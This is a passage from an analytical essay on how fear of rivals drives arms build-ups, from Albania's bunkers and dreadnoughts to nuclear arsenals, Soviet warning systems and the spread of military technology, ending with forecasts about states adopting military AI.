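The better-documented total for Albania's bunkers is a little over 170,000, though newspapers and guidebooks often give half a million and sometimes 750,000. The higher figures are round estimates that spread after the regime fell, when its secrecy had left later governments without a full account of what it had built. The lower total is about six bunkers per square kilometre, or one for every 18 Albanians, and means that workers finished about 25 a day for nineteen years. The number Hoxha intended to build is less certain.

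The prefabricated bunkers alone cost an estimated 2% of net material product, the communist measure of national output. Each is said to have cost as much as a two-room flat, in a country with a severe housing shortage. Josif Zagali, the engineer who designed the small domes, estimated that twenty of them cost as much as a kilometre of road. If so, 170,000 would have cost as much as about 8,500 kilometres of road. He also said that 70 to 100 people died each year building them.

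No invasion came, but this is poor evidence that the bunkers deterred one, because Albania's enemies might have left it alone anyway. The bunkers would probably have been of limited use in a war, since one or two men in a dome could not have held out for long and would have been hard to resupply. Albanians did use some of them in conflicts Hoxha had not planned for. Townspeople took up positions in them during the unrest of 1997, and villagers near the border sheltered in them from Serbian shelling in 1999.

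Albania's bunkers are a poor example of the security dilemma. Like the bars on a householder's windows in Jervis's example, they could not threaten anyone, and Albania's neighbours had no need to respond with bunkers. The programme grew because Hoxha believed in the threat of invasion and punished people who questioned his response to it. When the defence minister, Beqir Balluku, criticised the bunkers in 1974 and argued for a modern professional army, Hoxha had him executed. Zagali, who had given Hoxha the design he wanted, spent eight years in prison on false charges of sabotage. Construction stopped soon after Hoxha died.

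### Threat, prestige and error

| | Hellenistic galleys | Capital ships | Albanian bunkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Rival kings attacking ports | Rival fleets | Invasion by Yugoslavia, NATO or the Warsaw Pact |
| At the start | 170 rowers in a trireme | 21,000 tons, 12-inch guns and 11-inch armour in 1906 | No bunkers of this programme before 1967 |
| At the end | A reported 4,000 rowers in the "forty" | 72,000 tons, 18.1-inch guns and 16-inch armour in 1941 | A little over 170,000 |
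| The extreme version in war | No known battle | One battle against ships, then sunk by aircraft | No invasion, some use as shelters in the 1990s |
| What ended the growth | Cost and the rise of Rome | The 1922 treaty for a time, then aircraft | Hoxha's death |
| Main reason for the extreme | Prestige | A real threat, then a wrong guess about future war | An exaggerated threat that nobody could safely question |

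Each build-up began with an at least partly real danger, which explains the early stages much better than the last ones. Ports needed defending, and galleys somewhat larger than triremes helped to take them, but no siege required a "forty". But prestige wasn't entirely separate from security. According to the London Review of Books, Alexander's successors lacked his legitimacy, so a huge ship could help them look like kings. *Yamato* is the hardest of the three to judge. Japan faced a stronger rival and had a coherent plan, but it was wrong about which weapon would matter.

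The dreadnought competition is therefore the best support for the claim that fear and reaction to rivals drive weapons to extremes. Even in this case, rivals followed at very different speeds and for different reasons, and Germany slowed its building when it feared its neighbours on land more than Britain at sea.

These examples are famous for being extreme, so they cannot show how often fear has such results. Callixeinus described the "forty" at length because it was astonishing, and Athenaeus copied him for much the same reason. Most ships in the fleets were ordinary. In 315 BC Antigonus, Demetrius's father, had 240 warships, of which 90 were "fours" and only 13 were "nines" or "tens".

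Estimating how common extremes are would require a full list of the weapons that states bought out of fear in some period, along with the designs they considered but never built, and a count of how many grew out of all proportion. Many weapons on the list would look unremarkable. The navies that tripled the size of their battleships also feared one another's torpedoes, but most settled on a torpedo diameter of 21 inches before the First World War and kept it while improving range and speed. Over the following decades, infantry rifles moved to smaller calibres even as armies prepared for larger wars.

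## Extremes of nuclear armament

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union each feared the kind of single decisive blow Clausewitz had described, so they built far more bombs and far more powerful ones. They also looked for stranger ways to deliver them and for ways to retaliate even if their leaders were dead. Their reason was usually protection, but that explains some of these extremes much better than others.

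### The largest bombs

A bomb's yield is the energy of its explosion, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons (15,000 tons) and killed at least 70,000 people. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the United States pressed ahead with the hydrogen bomb, in which radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a capsule of fusion fuel and ignites it. Designers can make such a bomb more powerful by adding fuel. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes how far they took this.

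| Bomb | Yield | Multiple of Hiroshima | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | 15 kilotons | 1 | Used in war |
| American Castle Bravo test, 1954 | 15 megatons | 1,000 | Tested |
| American Mark 41 | About 25 megatons | About 1,700 | Fielded, but never tested at full strength |
| Soviet test of 30 October 1961 | 50 megatons | Over 3,300 | Tested once, at half its designed strength |
| Teller's Gnomon | 1,000 megatons | About 67,000 | Never built |
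| Teller's Sundial | 10,000 megatons | About 670,000 | Never built |

Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, proposed two bombs, Gnomon and Sundial, at a secret meeting in July 1954. Gnomon would have set off Sundial, which would have had a yield of 10,000 megatons. A 1963 study suggested that a weapon of that size, exploding 45 kilometres up, could start fires across an area about the size of France. The scientists who heard the proposal were shocked, and one objected that it would contaminate the Earth. The physicist I. I. Rabi thought it was probably an "advertising stunt". Teller's laboratory at Livermore nevertheless worked on Gnomon for several years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, but the test never took place. Sundial had little protective value, because a country that used it could not have kept the fallout away from its own people.

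The Soviet bomb had a clearer purpose. In 1961 the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles that could reach the United States, which had many times more nuclear weapons and kept many of them near Soviet borders. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in the middle of a crisis over Berlin and wanted to look strong. Soviet designers later recalled that they had partly taken the idea from speculation in the foreign press about gigaton bombs, which the United States did not have.

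The White House described the Soviet test as political rather than military. In private, scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory wanted to reconsider bombs of up to 1,000 megatons. A scientist at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, reported in early 1962 that the military would feel good with a few very large bombs in the stockpile, "even though no known targets justify such weapons". In March 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, formally asked for the highest-yield bomb that a B-52 could carry. The wish to match a rival was enough to prompt this request, but the United States never built the bomb.

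One reason was that the distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of a bomb's yield. In Wellerstein's example, a 10-megaton bomb does medium damage out to 9.4 miles and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. He calls the larger bomb only a little more than twice as damaging, which is true of the distance, but the damaged area is about 4.6 times as large. Since a bomb's weight rises roughly in line with its yield, ten 10-megaton bombs weigh about as much as one 100-megaton bomb and can damage more than twice the area.

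Better accuracy further weakened the case for large yields, especially against small, strong targets such as missile silos. A warhead's chance of destroying a silo depends on the cube root of its yield divided by its typical miss distance. Halving that distance has the same effect as multiplying the yield by eight, and cutting it to a tenth has the same effect as multiplying the yield by a thousand. The American Titan II missile, in service from 1963, carried a warhead of about 9 megatons. The Peacekeeper missile of 1986 carried up to ten warheads of about 0.3 megatons each, and each was more dangerous to a silo because it typically missed by roughly a tenth as much.

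But accuracy can't explain why the United States gave up on 100-megaton bombs in the early 1960s, when its missiles were still inaccurate. Accuracy also matters much less against a city. Wellerstein puts more weight on the difficulty of carrying such bombs, the spread of missiles with several warheads, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty allowed only underground tests, and no hole could contain a 50-megaton explosion, whose fireball has a radius of about three miles. President Kennedy had to choose between the treaty and very large bombs, and chose the treaty. McNamara then told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in the kind of bomb he had requested a few months earlier. His department still privately believed that such bombs were much better against deep bunkers, and the laboratories kept giant test casings ready for a decade in case the Soviet Union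 broke the treaty.

### The number of warheads

The total yield of the American stockpile peaked in 1960 at about 20,000 megatons, but the number of warheads kept rising until 1967, when it passed 31,000. The Soviet stockpile reached roughly 40,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) puts the world peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986.

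Two military aims create demand for warheads. The first is second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker. The second is counterforce targeting, which means aiming at the enemy's nuclear weapons to limit the damage they can do. Each side's counterforce weapons threaten the other's second-strike capability, so a buildup by one side gives the other a reason to build more, even if neither wants a war.

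A simplified example shows how quickly arsenals can grow. Suppose a warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo, so two warheads have a 96% chance if they fail independently. If the defender has 1,000 silos with one missile in each, an attacker needs 2,000 warheads to aim two at each silo, and about 40 missiles will survive. For 200 to survive, the defender needs 5,000 such silos, and the attacker then needs 10,000 warheads. In Richardson's terms, *k* is 2 because each missile one side adds gives the other a reason to add two warheads. Only a heavy cost burden could stop the growth.

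Missiles with several warheads made this worse. One missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos, but the enemy needed only two warheads to destroy it in its silo. This gave attack an advantage over defence, and each side had more reason to fire first in a crisis. Missile submarines had the opposite effect. An enemy can't aim at a submarine it can't find, so a state could secure its second strike without giving its rival thousands of new targets.

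A second strike alone does not require tens of thousands of warheads. In the late 1960s the US Defense Department calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching the Soviet Union would kill about 30% of its people and destroy about three-quarters of its industry. Doubling the number to 800 raised deaths to about 39% but hardly changed the damage to industry. A state needs more warheads than that to allow for losses and failures, but the United States and the Soviet Union built far more than any such allowance required. Counterforce targeting explains part of the excess, but it explains much less about the thousands of nuclear artillery shells, land mines and anti-aircraft missiles, which the armed services wanted for battles in Europe and at sea.

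Kristensen and colleagues estimate that nine states had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, roughly a sixth of the peak. Russia had 5,420 and the United States 5,042. China had 620, France 370 and Britain 225, while India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea each had between 60 and 190. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. This fits Richardson's prediction that a state will disarm when it no longer fears its rival, though Russia and the United States still have far more warheads than any other state.

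Fear of the Soviet Union led to arsenals of very different sizes. France and Britain decided that a few hundred warheads were enough, although their alliance with the United States made this easier. Other capable states gave up nuclear programmes altogether.

The world total is falling because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that they had already retired. But the number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, to about 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, expects new warheads to outnumber dismantled ones soon.

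### Nuclear-powered missiles and torpedoes

In 1957 the United States began Project Pluto to build a cruise missile with a nuclear engine. American planners worried that Soviet air defences would stop their bombers, and they were not yet sure that ballistic missiles would work. Air would rush into the front of the engine, pass through a hot reactor, and shoot out of the back. Because the engine burned no chemical fuel, the missile could fly enormous distances. The designers wanted it to travel near the ground at about three times the speed of sound and drop a dozen or more hydrogen bombs on separate targets.

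In May 1964, engineers in Nevada successfully ran a full-scale reactor on the ground for about five minutes. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July. Ballistic missiles had turned out to be faster and cheaper, and the Soviet Union could not stop them. Nobody had found a safe place to fly a missile whose unshielded reactor would have irradiated whatever lay beneath it, including allied countries on the way to the target. Officials also worried that the Soviet Union would feel obliged to build its own. The United States had the money, the skills and a working engine, so its decision to stop is a clear example of forbearance, though ballistic missiles made that decision much easier.

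Russia has since built a missile on the same basic principle. President Vladimir Putin announced the Burevestnik in 2018 as one of several weapons meant to overcome American defences, according to Scientific American's *Here’s How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works* (2025). Digi24's *Amenințări și teste eșuate*, a Romanian review of the programmes, reports that he linked these weapons to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. They also included Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, which could attack a port.

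The most important reported flight of the Burevestnik took place on 21 October 2025. The Russian general staff said the missile flew 14,000 kilometres in 15 hours, according to *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Arms Control Association, 2025). Norway confirmed the launch from Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, but the distance is Russia's claim. Putin said that "much work remains to be done" before the missile could go on combat duty (China Daily, 2025). In August 2026, *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (Nilsen, 2026) described ships and aircraft gathering around Novaya Zemlya. *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (The Insider, 2026) added that both of Russia's aircraft for tracking such flights had arrived. Nobody appears to have reported a launch by early October.

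Russia announced a test of Poseidon on 29 October 2025. On 26 July 2026 Putin said Russia was moving towards finishing it and putting it on combat duty, the state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Путин рассказал о постановке аппарата "Посейдон" на боевое дежурство* (2026). Neither weapon therefore seems to be in regular service.

Missile defence is a rather weak reason for Russia to build Poseidon and the Burevestnik today. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, while Russia has about 1,800 strategic warheads deployed. Russia's worry about missile defence makes more sense if an American first strike had already destroyed most of those warheads and the rest faced much larger defences. Poseidon could then be useful because it would arrive underwater. The Burevestnik would be less useful, because its reported flight averaged only about 930 kilometres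 an hour, roughly the speed of an airliner, and fighters might catch it if they could find it. Russia also called its Kinzhal missile impossible to intercept, but Digi24 reports that Ukraine says it has shot some down.

People have already died developing these weapons. According to The Moscow Times (2025), an explosion at a test site killed five people in 2019, and Russia's weather agency then reported radiation at 4 to 16 times the normal level. American officials linked the explosion to the Burevestnik. Russia said only that it had been testing a rocket engine with a nuclear power source.

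### Automatic retaliation and false warnings

Even a large arsenal can't deter an attack if nobody is left to order its use. A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can respond. Soviet leaders had more reason to fear one in late 1983, when the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany. They believed the missiles could reach Moscow in about ten minutes, although the official US range fell short of the city.

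The Soviet answer was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and designers, who broadly agree on the sequence. In a crisis, the leadership could switch the system on and give advance permission to retaliate. Sensors would then look for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected any and contact with the high command had failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch command rockets. As these flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

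In the most detailed of these accounts, people still had to switch Perimeter on and fire the rockets. Soviet designers had also considered a version without the crew, often called the "Dead Hand", but the leadership rejected it. Some former officials have described a more automatic system, and no public document settles the matter. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still on duty but did not explain how much it could do by itself.

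Perimeter might have made a nuclear war less likely. A leader who fears decapitation has to decide within minutes whether to launch, based on a warning that may be false. If he trusts that someone will retaliate even after his death, he can wait. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on the system, defended it for this reason. It could do little to deter the Americans, however, because the Soviet government kept it secret, and the outside world learned about it only in the 1990s. Its main benefit depended on whether it made Soviet leaders calmer, which is hard to verify.

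VRYAN, another Soviet system, probably made its users more afraid. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began a worldwide search for signs of a surprise nuclear attack, and it used a computer model to estimate the danger. Scharre told Rodriguez that the indicators included American stocks of donated blood and the whereabouts of senior leaders. But the KGB rewarded its officers for sending information, so they reported alarming signs whether or not they believed them. American intelligence advisers concluded in 1990 that the model had also scored overall Soviet power against a fixed American score of 100. A weak Soviet economy could therefore look like a growing risk of attack. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45, close to the 40 its operators considered critical.

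VRYAN's operators also had no way to check its estimates. Engineers can use pictures of tanks to test a program that recognises tanks, but nobody has records of surprise nuclear attacks to show what one looks like. Scharre expects intelligence agencies to use AI for similar forecasts anyway, though cautiously. SIPRI calls the extent of AI's use in nuclear command a growing uncertainty.

The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a computer at a Soviet warning centre reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he distrusted the new satellite system and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

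In the introduction to the interview, Rodriguez goes further than the evidence by stating that a report of an attack would "almost certainly" have led to a retaliatory strike. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors would have looked for confirmation from ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. But they would have had only minutes to check, and Soviet leaders already feared an attack that year. Perimeter, as Yarynich and others described it, waited for actual explosions, so it would have been safer against this kind of error than a policy of launching on warning.

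### Whether the extremes kept the peace

The best argument for these build-ups is that the certainty of retaliation prevented a third world war. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile for more than forty years and came close to fighting over Berlin and Cuba, but they never fought a major war against each other. Nuclear weapons probably contributed to this, since leaders on both sides talked and acted as though they did. It is much harder to show that the extremes were necessary. During the Cuban crisis in October 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen long-range missiles on its own territory, and the United States had an enormous advantage. Kennedy still did not want to risk an attack, because even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have destroyed American cities.

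The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence of a low accident risk than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, the world would still have had about a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 5% a year, that chance would have been about 2%. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is compatible with a risk that few people would accept from any other technology.

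Near misses are more direct evidence. In 1979 an American warning centre mistook a training exercise for a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In each case people found the mistake in time. Defenders of the system can reasonably say that its checks worked, but critics can answer that the checks had to work every time, and that the mistakes would have mattered much less if neither side had kept missiles ready to launch within minutes.

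Scharre describes this conflict as the "always/never dilemma". A state wants its nuclear weapons always to work when its leaders authorise them, and never to work when they don't. Warheads beyond those needed for a second strike do little for the first aim, and they give the state more weapons to guard and the enemy more targets. Putting missiles on submarines serves both aims better, because a crew that expects to survive an attack can wait for proof that one has happened. Even so, Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 2,100 American, Russian, British and French warheads are still on high alert. Some are on submarines, whose crews could safely wait. Others are in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a president who believed a false warning might feel he had to launch them before they were destroyed.

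## Why states copy their rivals' weapons, and what copying requires

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States first used one, but it tried for decades to match American aircraft carriers and never did. It faced the same rival and the same fear of attack in both cases. Fear can explain why a state wants a rival's weapon, but whether the state succeeds in copying it also depends on money, industry and how far its armed forces can change.

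### Emulation and selection

States can come to have similar weapons in two ways. In emulation, leaders see that something works for a rival and copy it. In selection, states that fail to adapt lose wars, territory or influence, so those that remain powerful are the ones that adapted, even if none of them deliberately copied a rival.

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, argued in 1979 that states are under constant "evolutionary pressure" to become more productive and better at fighting because there is no authority above them. Milner and Solstad cite him in *Technological Change and the International System*, and also quote Joseph Stalin, who put the idea more bluntly. Stalin used the danger of being eliminated as a reason to emulate the advanced countries, saying in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind them and had to catch up in ten: "Either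 we do it, or we shall go under."

If a capable state considers a rival's new weapon and decides not to adopt it, that is immediate evidence against emulation. It is evidence against selection only if the state then goes many years without suffering for the decision. Selection was harsher when conquerors regularly abolished the states they defeated. Conquerors have rarely done this since 1945, so a state that chooses its weapons badly usually survives.

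Waltz expected states to copy military technology quickly, but according to *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, later research found the process far more complicated. The paper cites Theo Farrell's work on the Irish Army after independence as evidence that armed forces often imitate the form of more powerful ones even when it isn't in their interest. A small air force, for example, might keep a few expensive crewed aircraft because great powers have them, and neglect cheap drones that would suit it better.

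Military–economic adaptationism is a broader version of the selection argument. It holds that economic and military competition confine technology and society to certain paths, whatever people would have preferred. The argument is strongest over centuries and across hundreds of states, because competition on that scale eliminates most arrangements that leave a state weak. Within one ministry over ten years, a budget, a law or a stubborn general can determine whether a weapon is adopted, and there may be no war to test the decision. A historian who finds that one admiral blocked a weapon and a theorist who finds that such weapons spread anyway can therefore both be right.

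Forecasts about military AI usually cover a few dozen capable states over the next ten or twenty years. That is a rather small scale for an argument about selection, and the evidence for such arguments mostly comes from much longer periods.

### Two centuries of railways and telephones

If fear of rivals drives adoption, states should adopt technology faster when the world is more competitive. Milner and Solstad tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Almost all of this adoption was copying in a loose sense, since most countries get the great majority of their technology from abroad.

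They treated the world as more competitive when states were more equal in power. For each state they averaged its share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. If the average shares of *n* states are *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, then:

concentration = √[(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

This measure is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. In a world of four states, where one had 70% of the power and the others 10% each, it would be 0.6. The real figure has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

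Their explanation rests on a simple model of disputes. Two states that disagree can each stand firm or back down. If one is much stronger, the weaker backs down. If they are closely matched, both stand firm and either may win. When power is very unequal, most disputes are mismatches, and a small gain in strength, such as a few more kilometres of railway, won't change who backs down. When power is more even, more disputes are close, so a modest gain is worth more to a government. Companies that would lose business to a new technology also want their country to win its disputes, so they have less reason to oppose it.

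The results fit the model. At the average level of concentration, the amount of each technology per person grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the growth rate rose to 5.6%, about 31% faster. The link between concentration and adoption became about 20% stronger when Milner and Solstad dropped televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a confrontation. Changes in concentration helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around.

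The link held when Milner and Solstad left out steel and energy, which are themselves close to being measures of technology and so might have produced it artificially. It also held when they allowed for the five years after each world war.

The finding depends heavily on scale. By itself, concentration accounts for about 40% of the yearly variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. For particular technologies in particular countries, concentration and several other factors together account for only about 9%. Some of that drop is expected because averaging over the whole world removes local differences. Even so, knowing how competitive the world was in a given year would help little in predicting whether a particular country adopted a particular technology that year.

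Sweden's railways show how the pressure might work in one country. By 1853 parliament had been debating and rejecting state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and attempts to build them with private capital had failed. Landowners feared the political effects of industry, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Then the Crimean War broke out between Russia and the Ottoman Empire, and Britain and France joined in 1854. Johan August Gripenstedt, a future finance minister, compared railways to fortifications, and the state soon committed to building the main lines. In the early 1870s it was spending almost 15% of its revenue on them.

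Speakers in the debate took the military value of railways for granted, so the new element was the danger. But the worldwide concentration of power had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. A war involving Russia, Sweden's neighbour, explains the change of mind more simply than that small shift does.

Most of the twenty technologies are civilian, and governments would want some of them, such as telephones, even without a rival. Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make computer chips, and to technology closely tied to weapons, such as missile guidance. When only a few states lead in these technologies, they can agree not to sell them. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way to limit the spread of nuclear technology.

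### Ten thousand years of weapons

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) covers 373 societies that occupied 35 small regions between the late Stone Age and the Industrial Revolution. Turchin and colleagues recorded which of 46 military technologies each society used, including kinds of metal, bow, armour and fortification. They then added these up into a single score for each region in each century, and looked for conditions in one century that predicted the score in the next.

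They expected population to matter because of an older model of technological growth:

*dT/dt* = *kNT*

Here *T* is the existing stock of technology, *N* is the world's population, and *k* is a constant. More people means more possible inventors, and a larger stock gives them more to build on.

World population, closeness to the Silk Routes, and the arrival of iron and cavalry all predicted better weapons a century later. Turchin and colleagues used closeness to the Silk Routes as a rough measure of contact with other societies. Iron and cavalry had the largest effect. A region one standard deviation ahead on them scored 0.047 standard deviations higher on weapons a century later, compared with 0.039 for population and 0.027 for contact. These effects look small because most of a region's score carries over from the century before. When Turchin and colleagues removed the terms for carry-over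 and shared culture, the remaining factors still explained 72% of the variation.

Cavalry is the clearest example of a threat that made others respond. Horse archers from the Eurasian steppe threatened the farming societies to their south, which built fortifications, developed armour and crossbows, and adopted cavalry themselves.

Turchin and colleagues found that neither a society's size nor its sophistication had a consistent effect on its weapons in the following century. They measured size by population, territory, largest town and levels of hierarchy, and sophistication by government, infrastructure, money and record-keeping. This is good evidence that, in the long run, states end up with the weapons that those around them have, regardless of their own capacity.

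But the data come in steps of 100 years, so a state that copied a weapon in ten years may look the same as one that took ninety. Many of the items, such as chain mail and crossbows, also needed far less industry than a modern warship. The analysis also cannot separate emulation from selection. When a region suddenly caught up, its people might have copied their neighbours' weapons, or a better-armed state might have conquered them and brought its own. Turchin and colleagues leave that question to future work, and they note that their method cannot prove that any of these factors caused the change.

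### Adoption capacity

Differences between states matter much more over shorter periods. Michael Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity explains these differences by two requirements that armed forces must meet to adopt an innovation.

One requirement for copying a weapon is money. The amount depends mostly on the price of each piece of hardware and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Merchants wanted railways for shipping goods, so dense networks spread around the world and no army could gain a lasting advantage from them. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, so a state that wants them has to pay for nearly everything itself.

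The other demand is organisational. An innovation is harder to adopt if it changes what a force sees as its main job or lowers the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. Horowitz expects forces to cope best if they are younger, spend heavily on research or define their job broadly.

Combining the two demands gives four cases.

| | Small organisational change | Large organisational change |
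|---|---|---|
| Low cost to the armed forces | Most states that want it get it quickly, and the first adopter soon loses its lead. Example: software that sorts drone video. | Many states own the parts, but only flexible forces use them well, and a weaker state may overtake a leading one. Example: railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century. |
| High cost to the armed forces | Rich states adopt, including the established powers, and poorer ones fall behind. Example: dreadnoughts. | Very few states adopt, and they keep their lead for a long time. Example: aircraft carriers. |

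European armies got railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. The Prussians were the first to work out how to combine them to move forces quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Acquiring dreadnoughts took money more than reorganisation, so Brazil could buy them without reforming its navy.

States that can't or don't want to meet the demands of copying a weapon have other choices. They can look for a way around it, as Russia is trying to do with its Poseidon torpedo. They can ally with a state that has it, which made it easier for Britain and France to keep small nuclear arsenals. Or they can stay neutral, as the Netherlands and Sweden did in the First World War, when neither had a dreadnought. A capable state may therefore reasonably decline a weapon, which makes it less certain that every capable state will adopt military AI.

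### Aircraft carriers

The Royal Navy was slow to see what its own invention could do because it was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and its senior officers had made their careers in them. The American and Japanese navies were still rising and had less invested in the battleship.

Once the carrier had proved effective, every navy knew what to copy, but few could do it. Only wealthy states can afford a carrier, and its crew must then learn to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet. Horowitz reports that the Soviet Union failed at this after decades of trying. When he wrote in 2018, the Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

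The Soviet failure is hard to reconcile with simple definitions of a capable state. The Soviet Union had the money, engineers and heavy industry to build a vast nuclear arsenal, and it had an obvious rival to copy, so any list of capable states in 1960 would have included it.

Horowitz admits that explanations based on a force's organisation risk becoming circular. Arguing that the Soviet navy must have lacked the right organisation would run this risk. The age of a force and its research budget are safer guides to its organisation.

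Some weapons are also so complex that money and flexibility may not be enough to copy them. Much of the technology in stealth aircraft, for example, depends on classified information and on parts that nobody sells. Horowitz treats stealth as an exception, uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few hundred years. If weapons keep growing more complex, however, such exceptions should become more common, and states will need to steal designs or spend many years working them out.

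### Electricity

AI resembles a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon such as the carrier or stealth aircraft. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies change armed forces differently than single weapons do, and they use electricity to show how.

Electricity had military uses almost everywhere, and together they transformed war, though no single use did. The French used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris in 1870–71, and navies later used electric current to fire their guns together from one control point. Armies relied on the telegraph and telephone, then radio, and, during the Second World War, radar.

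Hardly anyone foresaw how militaries would use electricity. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays and machines that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did more than almost anyone to bring electricity into his navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". By the First World War, ships could hardly operate without radio. The focus on dramatic weapons misled people about electricity, and Ding and Dafoe suspect that the focus on autonomous weapons is misleading people about AI in the same way.

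The effects also came slowly. Factories gained little from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor, but a lot from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the floor around it. In the United States, most of that change happened in the 1920s, about forty years after the main inventions. Armed forces were also slow to make full use of radio. The British fleet introduced it in 1900 and had a patchy worldwide network by 1914. The German air force fully equipped its aircraft with radio only in 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, partly because captains disliked a device that let people on land give them orders at sea.

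Some of the largest military gains from electricity were indirect. It made factories more productive, so a state could gain a great deal in war without inventing any electrical weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft when war began in 1914, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year.

These features lead Ding and Dafoe to expect that a general-purpose technology will favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. Their main evidence is a comparison of Russia with Britain. In 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, the Russian military jammed the radio signals of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. Ten years later, at Tannenberg, the Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones. The Russians also lacked the training to encrypt their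 messages, so the Germans could overhear their marching orders.

The Russian military had seen the importance of electricity and paid for research, training and equipment. But Russian industry depended on foreign firms for parts such as high-voltage transformers, and couldn't make them itself when the war cut off imports. Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

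To rule out the possibility that Russia was simply poor or badly organised, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a new weapon of the same period that depended on a narrower range of industry. Russia had 18 modern submarines before the war, and its best classes were as good as foreign ones. It trailed Britain by much less in submarines than in electrical equipment, which suggests that copying one weapon is easier than absorbing a technology that is used everywhere.

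This comparison has weaknesses. The army suffered the worst electrical failure, at Tannenberg, while the navy had the success with submarines, and the two services may have differed in quality. The submarines also depended on German engines, so the industrial problem affected them too. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that this is a single case. But the case does show that a state can be the first to use a technology in battle and still be among the last to benefit from it.

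### What this implies for military AI

Emulation, selection and adoption capacity all lead to much the same forecast for cheap AI software that fits into existing routines. Nearly every capable state, and many less capable ones, will probably buy it and issue it to units. Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing hardware, but running it takes far less, and a copy costs almost nothing. A program that sorts drone video also does not threaten any officer's career or change what an army is for.

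Most kinds of government have reasons to want military AI. Horowitz points out that democracies can use it to put fewer soldiers at risk. He and Robert Work both expect automation to appeal to autocracies. Rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, can use machines to make up for a shortage of recruits.

Horowitz disagrees with Ding and Dafoe about how such wide adoption would affect the balance of power. If military AI stays close to civilian AI, Horowitz expects leads to be short and the gap between states to narrow. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a few AI programs, like owning a single dynamo, gives a state little advantage. They expect states with many ordinary AI engineers to pull ahead, because each use needs people who can adapt a general model to a particular job. Both could be right if the first purchases narrow the gap and the slow work of putting AI into everything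 later widens it.

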